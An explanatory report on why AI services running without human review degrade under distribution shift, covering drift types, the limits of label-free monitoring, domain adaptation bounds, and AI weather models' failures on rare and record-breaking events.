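# Why pure AI services underperform when their data change

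## What is a pure AI service, and how can its data shift?

A pure AI service is an AI system in live use that no person reviews, corrects or updates. One example is a program that approves or refuses small loans without anyone checking its decisions or maintaining its model. Such services mostly depend on supervised machine learning, in which a program uses past cases with known outcomes to derive a rule for assigning outcomes to new cases. The rule works only as far as new cases resemble the old ones. Advocates of keeping people involved point to two resulting failures. A service may mishandle inputs so rare that its training data hold few or no examples of them, and it may keep applying a rule after the conditions behind it have changed. Whether these failures mean that a pure AI service underperforms depends on what it is compared with.

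### Pure and hybrid services

The idea of a pure AI service builds on the "predictive service", a term from information systems research. Baier, Kühl and Satzger (2019), in *How to Cope with Change?*, define this as a service that relies on the predictions of supervised models, runs fully on a company's production systems and continually issues new predictions. It may deliver the prediction itself, such as a demand forecast, or an action based on it, such as an automatic change to a production schedule. The definition doesn't specify whether a person intervenes between the prediction and its effect. In a pure AI service nobody does, and nobody maintains the model. The service may still retrain itself, as long as it receives the true outcomes without a person's help.

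The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has a near equivalent to a pure AI service: a decision based solely on automated processing, meaning there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The legal test applies to each decision, so a lender whose engineers rebuild its model every month may make solely automated decisions in law even though this report would call its service a hybrid. Owners do not always know which kind they have. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" as part of the process, as quoted by the legal publisher Chambers.

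In a hybrid service, people handle some cases, check outputs, supply true outcomes or change the model. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) describes several: a customer-support chatbot that hands unresolved requests to staff, an IT helpdesk where technicians take the complex tickets, and a fraud screen that clears routine transactions and forwards the uncertain ones to analysts.

Some of the work people do in these services is on single cases. They decide the cases that the AI passes to them, a step called escalation. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) calls this arrangement "Active Moderation": the system estimates how uncertain each prediction is and sends only the doubtful ones to a person, such as a forum moderator who decides whether to block a user. Its weakness is that confident mistakes never reach the moderator.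 People can also override the AI by replacing its output with their own decision. This can catch confident mistakes, but only if someone looks at the output.

Other jobs concern the model. People supply labels, which are the true outcomes of cases; in a chemical plant, laboratory staff might test selected samples and record their real quality. People can also watch the incoming data for signs of change, and alter the model by rebuilding it, adding a fixed rule or giving it a new input. *Augmenting the algorithm* (Grønsund and Aanestad, 2020) followed an organisation in international maritime trade for two years after it introduced an algorithm for data analysis and prediction. Human work there took new forms rather than disappearing. People established a "ground truth", audited the outputs against it, and altered both the algorithm and the system that gathered its data.

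Researchers have studied these jobs very unevenly. Baier and colleagues examined 34 papers on supervised models facing changing data. Experts helped devise the model's input variables in 18 of the papers, provided labels in 17, helped build the model in 2, and helped detect change in 1. Baier and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and it covers published research designs, so it is weak evidence about what companies do.

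Of the 34 papers in the same survey, 21 assumed that every label becomes available and none dealt with having no labels at all, although Baier and colleagues judge that limited and missing labels are the usual case in real applications. A weather service learns the next day whether it rained, but a company that surveys its customers gets answers only from those who choose to reply. A machine part's condition may be measurable on a test bench with special sensors but not once the part is in use. Even when labels do arrive, the label delay, which is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label, may be long.

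### The process behind the data

Whatever in the world produces the inputs that a service receives and the outcomes that it predicts is the data-generating process. Write X for the input (a transaction, an X-ray), Y for the outcome (fraud or not, pneumonia or not) and Z<sub>t</sub> for the state of the process at time t. The service receives X and perhaps, later, Y. It never receives Z<sub>t</sub>. The hidden state determines how often each pairing of input and outcome occurs:

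P<sub>t</sub>(X, Y) = P(X, Y | Z<sub>t</sub>)

The left-hand side is the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes at time t. If the model was trained under state Z<sub>0</sub>, it has in effect estimated P(Y | X, Z<sub>0</sub>), the probability of each outcome for a given input under that state. It will apply the same estimate under every later state unless it is updated. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, similarly describes a "source" that generates each case. Random noise does not count as drift on this account, because it scatters individual cases without changing the source.

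The hidden state includes latent variables, which affect the data but which the service does not observe. Baier (2021), in *Concept Drift Handling in Information Systems*, gives the example of a shopper who receives a large pay rise. The shop's recommendation system has no record of the rise, but the shopper starts to buy more organic products and the old recommendations no longer suit them.

A change in a latent variable, one missing from the data, can make a model's predictions wrong even when every causal relation stays the same. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, illustrate this with a treatment that doctors give more often to severely ill patients, in a dataset that doesn't record severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe cases recover under treatment. If half of the treated patients are severe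 cases, 70% of the treated recover. If the severe share rises to 80%, only 58% do. The treatment works as well as before for each kind of patient, but a model that predicts recovery from treatment alone would still predict 70%, which is twelve percentage points too high.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the joint distribution in use. One can split a joint distribution into factors in two ways:

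P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The usual types of shift are changes in one of these factors.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y | X) stays the same. Barboza and colleagues describe a car detector trained only on images from sunny days. Images taken in rain or snow look different from the training images, but the correct label for a car is the same in any weather.

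Label shift is a change in P(Y), how common each outcome is, while P(X | Y), how each kind of case looks, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical model that reads chest X-rays. When the model is trained in August, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January, it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become far more common, but it still looks the same on an X-ray.

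Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), meaning that the same input now goes with a different outcome. Baier gives the example of a sports shop's recommendation system. A customer who wants running shoes buys a pair and then takes up cycling, so running shoes are no longer relevant. If the shop had only stocked new models while the customer still wanted running shoes, the inputs would have changed but not the right answer.

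These types overlap. Suppose that 90% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, fewer than 1 in 100 of those who cough have it. When 5% have it, the figure is 32 in 100. The disease and its symptoms are the same, but P(Y | X) has risen more than thirtyfold, so a label shift can also produce concept drift. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) defines the three types in the same way and notes that in practice they rarely occur in isolation.

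Terms are used inconsistently in the literature, so it helps to check each author's definitions when reading further. Many writers, including Žliobaitė and Barboza and colleagues, apply "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. Baier lists "label shift" as a name for a change in P(Y | X) with the inputs unchanged, which is close to the opposite of what Lipton and colleagues mean by it. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) includes tables that match up the competing names.

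### Sudden, gradual, recurring, rare

Shifts also differ in their timing. A sudden shift replaces one state of the process with another at once, as when demand for face masks jumped in online shops at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In a gradual shift, the old and new states coexist until the new one slowly takes over, so the first few cases from the new state are easy to mistake for noise, as Žliobaitė points out. Many authors also distinguish incremental change, which is a long series of small steps, such as a population's slow turn towards organic food. Baier and colleagues merge it with gradual change because people can seldom tell the two apart in real cases.

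Recurring change brings back a state that the process has been in before. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) cites the fraud patterns that surge every year around Black Friday. If the timing were regular, a model could take the date as an input. Recurring change is harder to handle when its timing varies. Ice cream sales, for example, peak every summer but start to climb in a different week each year, depending on the weather.

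Changes in data differ in frequency as well as speed. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines drift frequency as the number of drifts that begin within a given period. A market crash is abrupt and rare, while fraudsters' tactics may change continually, shifting a little every week. Žliobaitė argues that both speed and frequency are relative to the stretch of data being examined.

Infrequent and continual changes cause different problems. An infrequent input change is a kind of input, or a change in the inputs, so rare that training data contain few or no examples of it. It need not involve a lasting shift in the process. For example, if a street floods once in twenty years, five years of training data may contain no flood even though the climate hasn't changed. Under continual change, the model has plenty of examples, but they become increasingly outdated. Methods for handling drift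 mostly address continual change. In process mining, the analysis of companies' event records, a momentary change counts as an outlier or "blip", and *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) notes that drift methods there usually deal only with permanent changes. Baier also excludes outliers from concept drift and warns that a model that adjusts to them will predict badly. That advice is sensible for protecting average accuracy, but it doesn't help a model handle rare inputs such as the flooded street.

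### Two ways to lose validity

Baier and colleagues trace the decline of a predictive service to two causes. The first is a change in the environment that occurs independently of the service. For example, sensors on a production machine wear out and their readings drift, so a reading that used to accompany a good product now accompanies a bad one. The second is a change caused by using the service. For example, a policing service marks certain neighbourhoods as high-risk, police step up their presence there, and recorded crime falls. The service still ranks those neighbourhoods as high-risk, so its recommendations are no longer valid. In the notation above, the service's outputs help to change Z<sub>t</sub> in the policing example but not in the factory. If the altered data then go into training, the result is a feedback loop, in which a service's outputs change the data that it, or a later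 version, learns from.

The same paper assumes, without measuring it, that every predictive service faces a changing environment sooner or later, and that only the time this takes varies. The assumption is hard to dispute, but it is so broad that a service that holds up for ten years and one that fails within a month would both satisfy it.

### Underperforming compared with what?

A service can perform worse than it used to, worse than people working alone, or worse than people and AI working together. The same service can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a week and must assign each to the right account. The table shows invented counts of correct assignments.

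| | At launch | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Pure AI service | 960 | 910 |
| Clerks alone | 900 | 880 |
| Clerks and AI together | 970 | 950 |

After a year in which new suppliers have changed the look of the invoices, the pure AI service gets 910 right, 50 fewer than at launch. That is still 30 more than the clerks, but 40 fewer than the hybrid service. The service has deteriorated, but the decision to replace the clerks can still be defended. The clerks also get fewer right than before, because unfamiliar invoices confuse people too. A fair comparison with people therefore needs both sets of results from the same period and, ideally, on the same cases. Comparing the service's 910 with the clerks' old figure of 900 would show a lead of 10 instead of 30.

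The bottom row will not necessarily hold the highest numbers. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), distinguishes "human augmentation", where people with AI do better than people alone, from "human-AI synergy", where they do better than either people or AI alone. Their 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, finds augmentation on average but not synergy, in experiments with generative AI that were not designed around shifting data. *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) found that staff at a bakery company who overrode the AI's sales forecasts made them worse overall. A study that reports only that people did better with AI than without it therefore does not show that people and AI together did better than the AI alone.

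## Why can't a service tell from its inputs that its rules are out of date?

Until a pure AI service receives the true outcomes of its cases, it can check only its inputs and its own predictions. These checks can show that different kinds of cases are arriving, but they can't detect concept drift, in which the same kinds of cases start to have different outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that the wait for true outcomes, called the label delay, can be 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit.

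### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a model flags every payment with a certain feature, such as an unusual combination of device and delivery address. In this invented example, one payment in ten has the feature, and 80% of those payments are fraudulent, compared with 1% of the rest. The model's error rate, which counts both honest payments it flags and fraudulent ones it misses, is 2.9%.

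Then the fraudsters change tactics and mostly stop making payments with the feature. A larger number of honest customers start making them, so the feature is as common as before. Now 10% of payments with the feature are fraudulent, as are 9% of payments without it. The last two columns of the table give errors as a share of all payments.

| | Share of payments | Fraud before | Fraud after | Errors before | Errors after |
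|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature (flagged) | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| Without it (not flagged) | 90% | 1% | 9% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| All payments | 100% | 8.9% | 9.1% | 2.9% | 17.1% |

The error rate is almost six times what it was, and is now above the 9.1% a service would get by flagging nothing. Yet the model receives the same mix of payments as before and flags the same share of them, and the total amount of fraud has hardly changed.

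No monitor that works from inputs alone can detect this change. A monitor takes a batch of inputs and either raises an alarm or doesn't. It may also use the model's predictions and confidence scores, but the model computes these from the inputs, so they add no information about the outcomes. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after the change, then

P(alarm | after) = P(alarm | before)

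A monitor that gives false alarms 5% of the time before the change will therefore raise an alarm 5% of the time after it, which is no better than chance. A larger batch or a more sophisticated test doesn't help, and a person who saw only the same inputs would do no better.

Solozobov checked this on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club by changing the outcomes but not the inputs. Four monitors tracked the loans' features, the model's scores and two measures of its certainty, and none of their readings changed at all. That result was guaranteed by the test's design, so it doesn't show how often such drift occurs.

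In practice, a change in outcomes often comes with some change in the inputs. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that detectors that work without labels assume the two kinds of change tend to happen together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) therefore aims to detect only drift that alters the inputs. Fraudsters who change tactics will usually, but not necessarily, alter something in the payment records.

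A few true outcomes quickly show whether the rules are out of date. Someone who investigates twenty flagged payments would expect to find 16 frauds under the old conditions and about 2 under the new ones. If nothing had changed, the chance of finding two or fewer would be about 3 in 100 billion. Twenty cases are enough because the reviewer only has to estimate the share of flags that are correct, not work out the new rule. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the similar point that an audit has to estimate only one rate when random errors corrupt the outcomes but the inputs stay the same. It also matters which payments the reviewer picks. Twenty unflagged payments would contain about two frauds after the change, but there is a 15% chance that they would contain none.

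### The domain adaptation bound

Domain adaptation is the problem of applying a model trained in one setting, the source, to another, the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a yes-or-no classifier in the target setting. If H is the set of rules that the model could have learned and h is any one of them, then

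ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + ½ d<sub>HΔH</sub>(D<sub>S</sub>, D<sub>T</sub>) + λ

- **ε<sub>T</sub>(h)** is the rule's error rate in the target setting, which is what the owner of a service wants to know.
- **ε<sub>S</sub>(h)** is its error rate in the source setting. Labelled source data give an estimate of it.
- **½ d<sub>HΔH</sub>(D<sub>S</sub>, D<sub>T</sub>)** measures how far the inputs differ. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and this term is the largest gap between those shares over all pairs of rules. It needs no labels. One can approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs: the worse the classifier does, the smaller the difference.
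- **λ** is the lowest combined error that any single rule in H achieves when one adds its source error to its target error, or min<sub>h</sub> [ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + ε<sub>T</sub>(h)].

When the input difference is estimated from samples, the bound includes another term for sampling error, 4√((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′), where m′ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each setting and d measures how flexible the rules in H are. The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The sampling error term shrinks as the samples grow.

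However, more unlabelled data don't help estimate λ, because λ includes an error rate in the target setting, and calculating an error rate requires true outcomes. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* calls the corresponding term in this family of bounds "nonestimable".

In the fraud example, λ is the only term on the right-hand side that changes. With one yes-or-no feature there are four possible rules: flag payments that have it, flag payments that lack it, flag everything, or flag nothing. While conditions stay the same, the model's rule has the lowest combined error, so λ is 2.9% + 2.9% = 5.8%. After the change, flagging nothing has the lowest combined error, and λ is 8.9% + 9.1% = 18%. The source error remains 2.9% and the input difference remains zero, so the bound rises from 8.7% to 20.9% without any change in the inputs that the service could detect.

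The same paper has a simpler version of the bound, which replaces λ with the average difference between the old and new probability of fraud for the same payment. Here that average is 14.2 percentage points, and adding it to 2.9% gives exactly the new error rate of 17.1%.

Ben-David and colleagues expected such differences to be small in practice. Their example is a spam filter trained on one group of users and then used for a new user, and people mostly agree on what counts as spam. The expectation is less safe for fraud, because fraudsters have a reason to change the data they generate.

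### Impossibility results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, no method can manage without knowing λ. They constructed two target settings with identical inputs and opposite outcomes, both consistent with the same labelled source data. A learner gets the same information in both. Whatever rule it produces, the error rates in the two settings add up to 100%, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

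This holds even when the source and target inputs are almost indistinguishable and no input's outcome changes between the settings. In the construction, the source inputs are like the odd-numbered marks on a very fine ruler, and the target inputs are like the even-numbered ones. The two sets are close together but share no points, so the outcomes in one don't constrain the outcomes in the other. In real data, similar inputs usually have similar outcomes, but that is an extra assumption.

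Re-weighting, which gives more influence to source cases that resemble the target inputs, doesn't solve the problem. The same paper gives two examples with identical inputs and source data. Re-weighting cuts the error rate from 100% to nearly zero in one and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that working out how accurate an existing model is on new data is, in general, no easier than finding the best possible rule. Even complete knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs is enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if further assumptions leave just one possible P(Y | X) in the target setting.

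The same change in inputs can fit two explanations equally well, even when they imply very different error rates. In the previous section's example, about 10% of all patients coughed when 0.1% had pneumonia. Suppose that 14% now cough, and that a model always predicts "no pneumonia". Under label shift, pneumonia has risen to 5% of patients, so the model is wrong 5% of the time. Under covariate shift, a coughing patient is as likely to have pneumonia as before, so the model is wrong only about 0.13% of the time. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

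The problem remains when a model can give several answers instead of one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies prediction sets, which are lists of answers meant to include the right one with a stated probability. To reach that probability under every change in outcomes that is consistent with the unlabelled inputs, a method has to include answers that don't belong in the list if the change hasn't happened.

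### How input monitors work

Many changes alter the inputs, and monitors can detect those. The most common method is a two-sample test, which compares a reference batch of inputs with a recent one and calculates how likely such a difference would be if both came from the same distribution. For a numerical feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 30% of old loans and 45% of new ones are below $5,000, and the gap is no wider at any other amount, the statistic is 0.15.

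Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used this statistic in yearly checks on 1.35 million loans. They averaged it over all numerical features, averaged a comparable measure over the categorical features, and weighted the two averages equally. After moderate drift, they adjusted the model only if labelled outcomes showed that its probabilities had become unreliable.

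Other monitors track the model's confidence. A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these often falls when an input is unfamiliar, so a drop in its average can signal trouble. In the fraud example the average wouldn't drop, because the model still assigns an 80% chance of fraud to flagged payments and 1% to the rest. Those probabilities imply an error rate of 2.9%, no matter how wrong they have become.

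Both kinds of monitor do well on many harmful shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 existing monitors on 14 shifts with models for tabular data. It counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, as it did in seven of them. A two-sample test detected six of those seven at least 91% of the time, and a simple confidence monitor detected six at least 96% of the time.

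A monitor that reduces each input to a single score can miss even a large change in the inputs. In *Conformal Blindness* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry simulated massive shifts that left the distribution of these scores exactly the same. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), the same author replaced images of handwritten digits with images of letters chosen to have matching scores, and the monitor did not detect the change. Both shifts were constructed deliberately, so they show that such failures can happen, but not that they are common.

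### Why monitors alarm at harmless changes

Suppose the share of payments with the suspicious feature falls from 10% to 5%, while the fraud rate stays at 80% for payments with the feature and 1% for the rest. The fraud model's error rate improves from 2.9% to about 2.0%. But a test on 1,000 payments would find about 50 with the feature instead of about 100, and would almost certainly raise an alarm. The same test would miss the change that raised the error rate to 17.1%.

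An input monitor responds to a shift anywhere in the inputs, but accuracy falls only if more cases land where the model makes mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues proved that monitors of this general type can't respond only to harmful shifts. In five of their seven harmless shifts, the two-sample test that had done so well on the harmful ones raised an alarm practically every time. In a dataset on adults' incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points, yet 12 of the 15 existing monitors still raised an alarm practically every time.

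Large samples make this worse, because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered to the business. In the fraud data used in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the inputs shifted over four successive periods of 59,054 payments each, but a classifier trained on earlier payments showed no statistically significant loss of performance in any of them. False alarms create work because someone has to obtain labels to find out whether each alarm matters, as *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) notes.

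### Estimating accuracy with extra assumptions

The impossibility results concern methods that must work for every possible change. A service can estimate its new error rate if it can rule some changes out. Under covariate shift, if the new inputs fall within the range of the old ones, it can weight each labelled case by how much more or less common its input has become. Under label shift, it can estimate the new mix of outcomes and weight the labelled cases to match. But it is hard to know which assumption holds.

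Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the effect of choosing wrongly. Their model predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity may fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a fault in the data pipeline has filled some records with zeros. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and tried two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the average error of each estimate and the error from assuming that performance hasn't changed.

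| True cause | Assume no change | Assume changed behaviour | Assume faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is right, but does worse than no method when that assumption is wrong. When both causes were present, assuming no change gave the best result of the three. Leest and colleagues propose tracking pipeline faults directly and modelling both causes together, which generally improved the estimates. This works because it adds information that the inputs don't contain.

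Another approach assumes that confidence and accuracy are related in the same way after the shift. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's known accuracy. They then estimate the model's accuracy on new cases as the share of those cases above the same threshold. On most of their image and text benchmarks, the better version of this method had an average error of about five percentage points or less. When the new data contained kinds of object missing from training, such as unfamiliar breeds of a known animal, the average error rose to between 7 and 18 points. In the fraud example, the estimate wouldn't change at all.

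Some newer monitors measure disagreement between models. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) generate many slightly different versions of a model and record how far the most divergent one departs from the original on familiar data. Greater disagreement on a new batch triggers an alarm. They tested this monitor on hospital records with a model that predicts death within 14 days. The monitor raised few alarms in the years after training, when accuracy barely dropped, but did raise them when a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was applied to other age groups and performed much worse. It was less reliable on small batches, detecting a harmful shift only 38% of the time with ten cases from a heart disease dataset.

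The guarantees for this method depend on assumptions about the shift and the true outcomes. If fraud changes while payments look the same, the versions will disagree exactly as often as before. The 2026 study of tabular models proposes a related monitor, and the better of its two variants detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time. However, the study explicitly excludes concept drift and pure label shift. The reported results also came from tuning the monitor on known examples of shifted data, which a live service may lack, although a fixed setting performed about as well on average.

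A monitor with even a few labels doesn't need such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine one labelled case with 15 unlabelled ones at each step. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the model's average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled cases. A monitor that used only the unlabelled cases raised no alarm during the test. Detection therefore depended mainly on the labels, and adding the unlabelled images brought the alarm forward by about 40 steps. A pure AI service can use this method only where some outcomes arrive without a person's help, as they do for a weather forecast.

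## Why are infrequent changes in the input so hard to handle?

A pure AI service can fail on a rare kind of input even if the right response to it never changes. Such inputs are scarce in the training data and may fall outside the range the data cover, and the model may answer wrongly with high confidence. Retraining may not help, because it can discard old rare cases and often comes too late for new ones.

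### One request in 100,000

Suppose a service always mishandles a situation that arises once in every 100,000 requests. A log of a million requests would contain about ten such cases, and they would lower the service's average accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points. Now suppose an unusual event, such as a power cut that switches off the traffic lights along a robotaxi's routes, raises the rate to one request in 20. Accuracy would fall by five percentage points, although the model and the right answers had not changed.

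If the service receives 100,000 requests a day, it normally makes one such error a day. During the event it makes 5,000 a day, which is as many as it would normally make in almost 14 years. A small team of reviewers, if the service had one, would be overwhelmed.

Average accuracy gives a developer little reason to fix the problem in advance. Suppose another version of the model handles the situation perfectly but makes 20 extra errors per million ordinary requests. Under normal conditions, it makes ten more errors per million requests overall, so a developer who compares averages will reject it, even though it would make almost 50,000 fewer errors per million during the event. Standard training has the same bias because it adjusts a model to reduce its average error.

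Ten cases are also too few to measure reliability well. If the developer sets aside a fifth of the log for testing, the test set will contain about two of them, and there is a 14% chance that it will contain none. Even a model that gets all ten right may not be reliable, since one that fails 26% of the time would still do so about once in 20 attempts.

### Too few examples

Weather forecasting is a good test of how AI handles rare inputs, because scientists know the physics of the atmosphere and have recorded rare events for decades. Numerical models calculate future weather from physical equations. AI models learn patterns from past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of global conditions by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Severe storms make up a small part of such data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites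 an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations.

AI models can underestimate rare events even when their training data include stronger ones. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined five of the heaviest rainstorms outside the tropics between 2020 and 2023, each with at least 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, had been trained on data that included a similar storm with 126 mm, but its five-day forecasts for the five storms peaked at only 30 to 60 mm.

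Rarity is only part of the explanation. If a model forecasts a downpour in slightly the wrong place, standard training penalises it once for predicting rain where none fell and again for missing the rain nearby. A weaker, more spread-out forecast gets a better score, so models learn to smooth out small, intense features. Sun and colleagues found this smoothing in GraphCast and, more severely, in another AI model called FuXi. For a storm in Dubai in 2024, FuXi forecast a peak of 44 mm one day ahead but only about 25 mm five days ahead. Rarity alone can't explain the lower figure, because both forecasts were for the same storm.

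Developers can make rare cases count for more in training. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which learned from about 20 terabytes of global weather data and only about 10 megabytes of records on nearly 5,000 cyclones. Its training included separate targets for each storm's position, strength and size, so that the storms were not lost in the global average. At long range, adding the cyclone records made forecasts as accurate as those the model would otherwise have issued about six hours later.

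### Beyond the observed range

Some inputs are more extreme than anything in the training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested AI weather models on such cases in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). For every place and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, then collected all the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. The 2020 set contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These totals count each grid point and time separately, so one heatwave can contribute many records.

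The study compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution numerical model. Over all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts), and all three AI models forecast wind better. On the record-breaking events, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts.

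The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. They forecast heat records as too cool and cold records as too warm, as if their predictions were capped near the old extremes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the models work. An AI model fits patterns to past data, which don't determine what it should predict outside their range. The equations in a numerical model still apply at temperatures that no one has recorded.

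A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained the AI model FourCastNet on five versions of the same data, with five copies of the model for each version. One version excluded every sample with a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 or above, which took out a quarter of the data. Another excluded a quarter at random but kept all the strong storms. The paper then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and Category 5 in these data corresponds to less than about 970 hectopascals (hPa).

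| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All data | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed | About the same |
| Strong storms removed worldwide | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean basin | Pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

The models trained without strong storms were about as accurate on global weather as the others. But when Sun and colleagues started a forecast from a storm that was already strong, these models predicted that it would weaken towards the range in their training data. The global score did not reflect this failure, just as the average did not in the one-in-100,000 example.

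The last row of the table shows that a model can handle an event that is new to one region if similar events have happened elsewhere. The 2024 Dubai storm is another example. It brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data. GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues' 2026 study further trained GraphCast on altered data, in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never brought more than 30 mm in 12 hours. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm, while its global accuracy hardly changed. The data for Dubai were unchanged, so the original forecast must have relied on heavier storms elsewhere. Sun and colleagues call this "translocation". They distinguish it from extrapolation, in which a model would infer a stronger event from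 weaker ones, and found no evidence of the latter. By the same reasoning, a driving system might cope with a flooded street in a city that has never flooded if its training data included floods in other cities.

When no similar event exists anywhere, developers can try to simulate one. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly changed the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm turned west, much as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. One use they suggest for such storms is as synthetic training data, though this would help only with the rare events that someone thought to simulate.

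### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A model isn't necessarily less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Many classifiers calculate a score s and convert it into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). Suppose that a fraud model's score rises in proportion to the size of a payment, and that the largest payment in its training data has a score of 3, or a 95% probability of fraud. A payment twice as large has a score of 6, or a 99.8% probability, so the model is more confident about a payment larger than any in its training data.

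Weather services often run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions or models, and have high confidence when the forecasts agree. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 mph in 24 hours. Sun and colleagues produced 255 forecasts of Lee with the models trained without strong storms, and all of them predicted that it would weaken at first. Because the forecasts agreed, a system that passed only uncertain cases to a person would not have passed on this one.

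Physics-based ensembles can be overconfident too. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined record-breaking heat in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble from Google. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9% to 16%.

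### Old cases dropped, new cases too late

Retraining on recent data helps a service follow continual change, but it can remove the few examples of rare situations from the training data. If the service in the earlier example retrains on its latest 100,000 requests instead of its latest million, it will have one example of the rare situation on average, and a 37% chance of having none.

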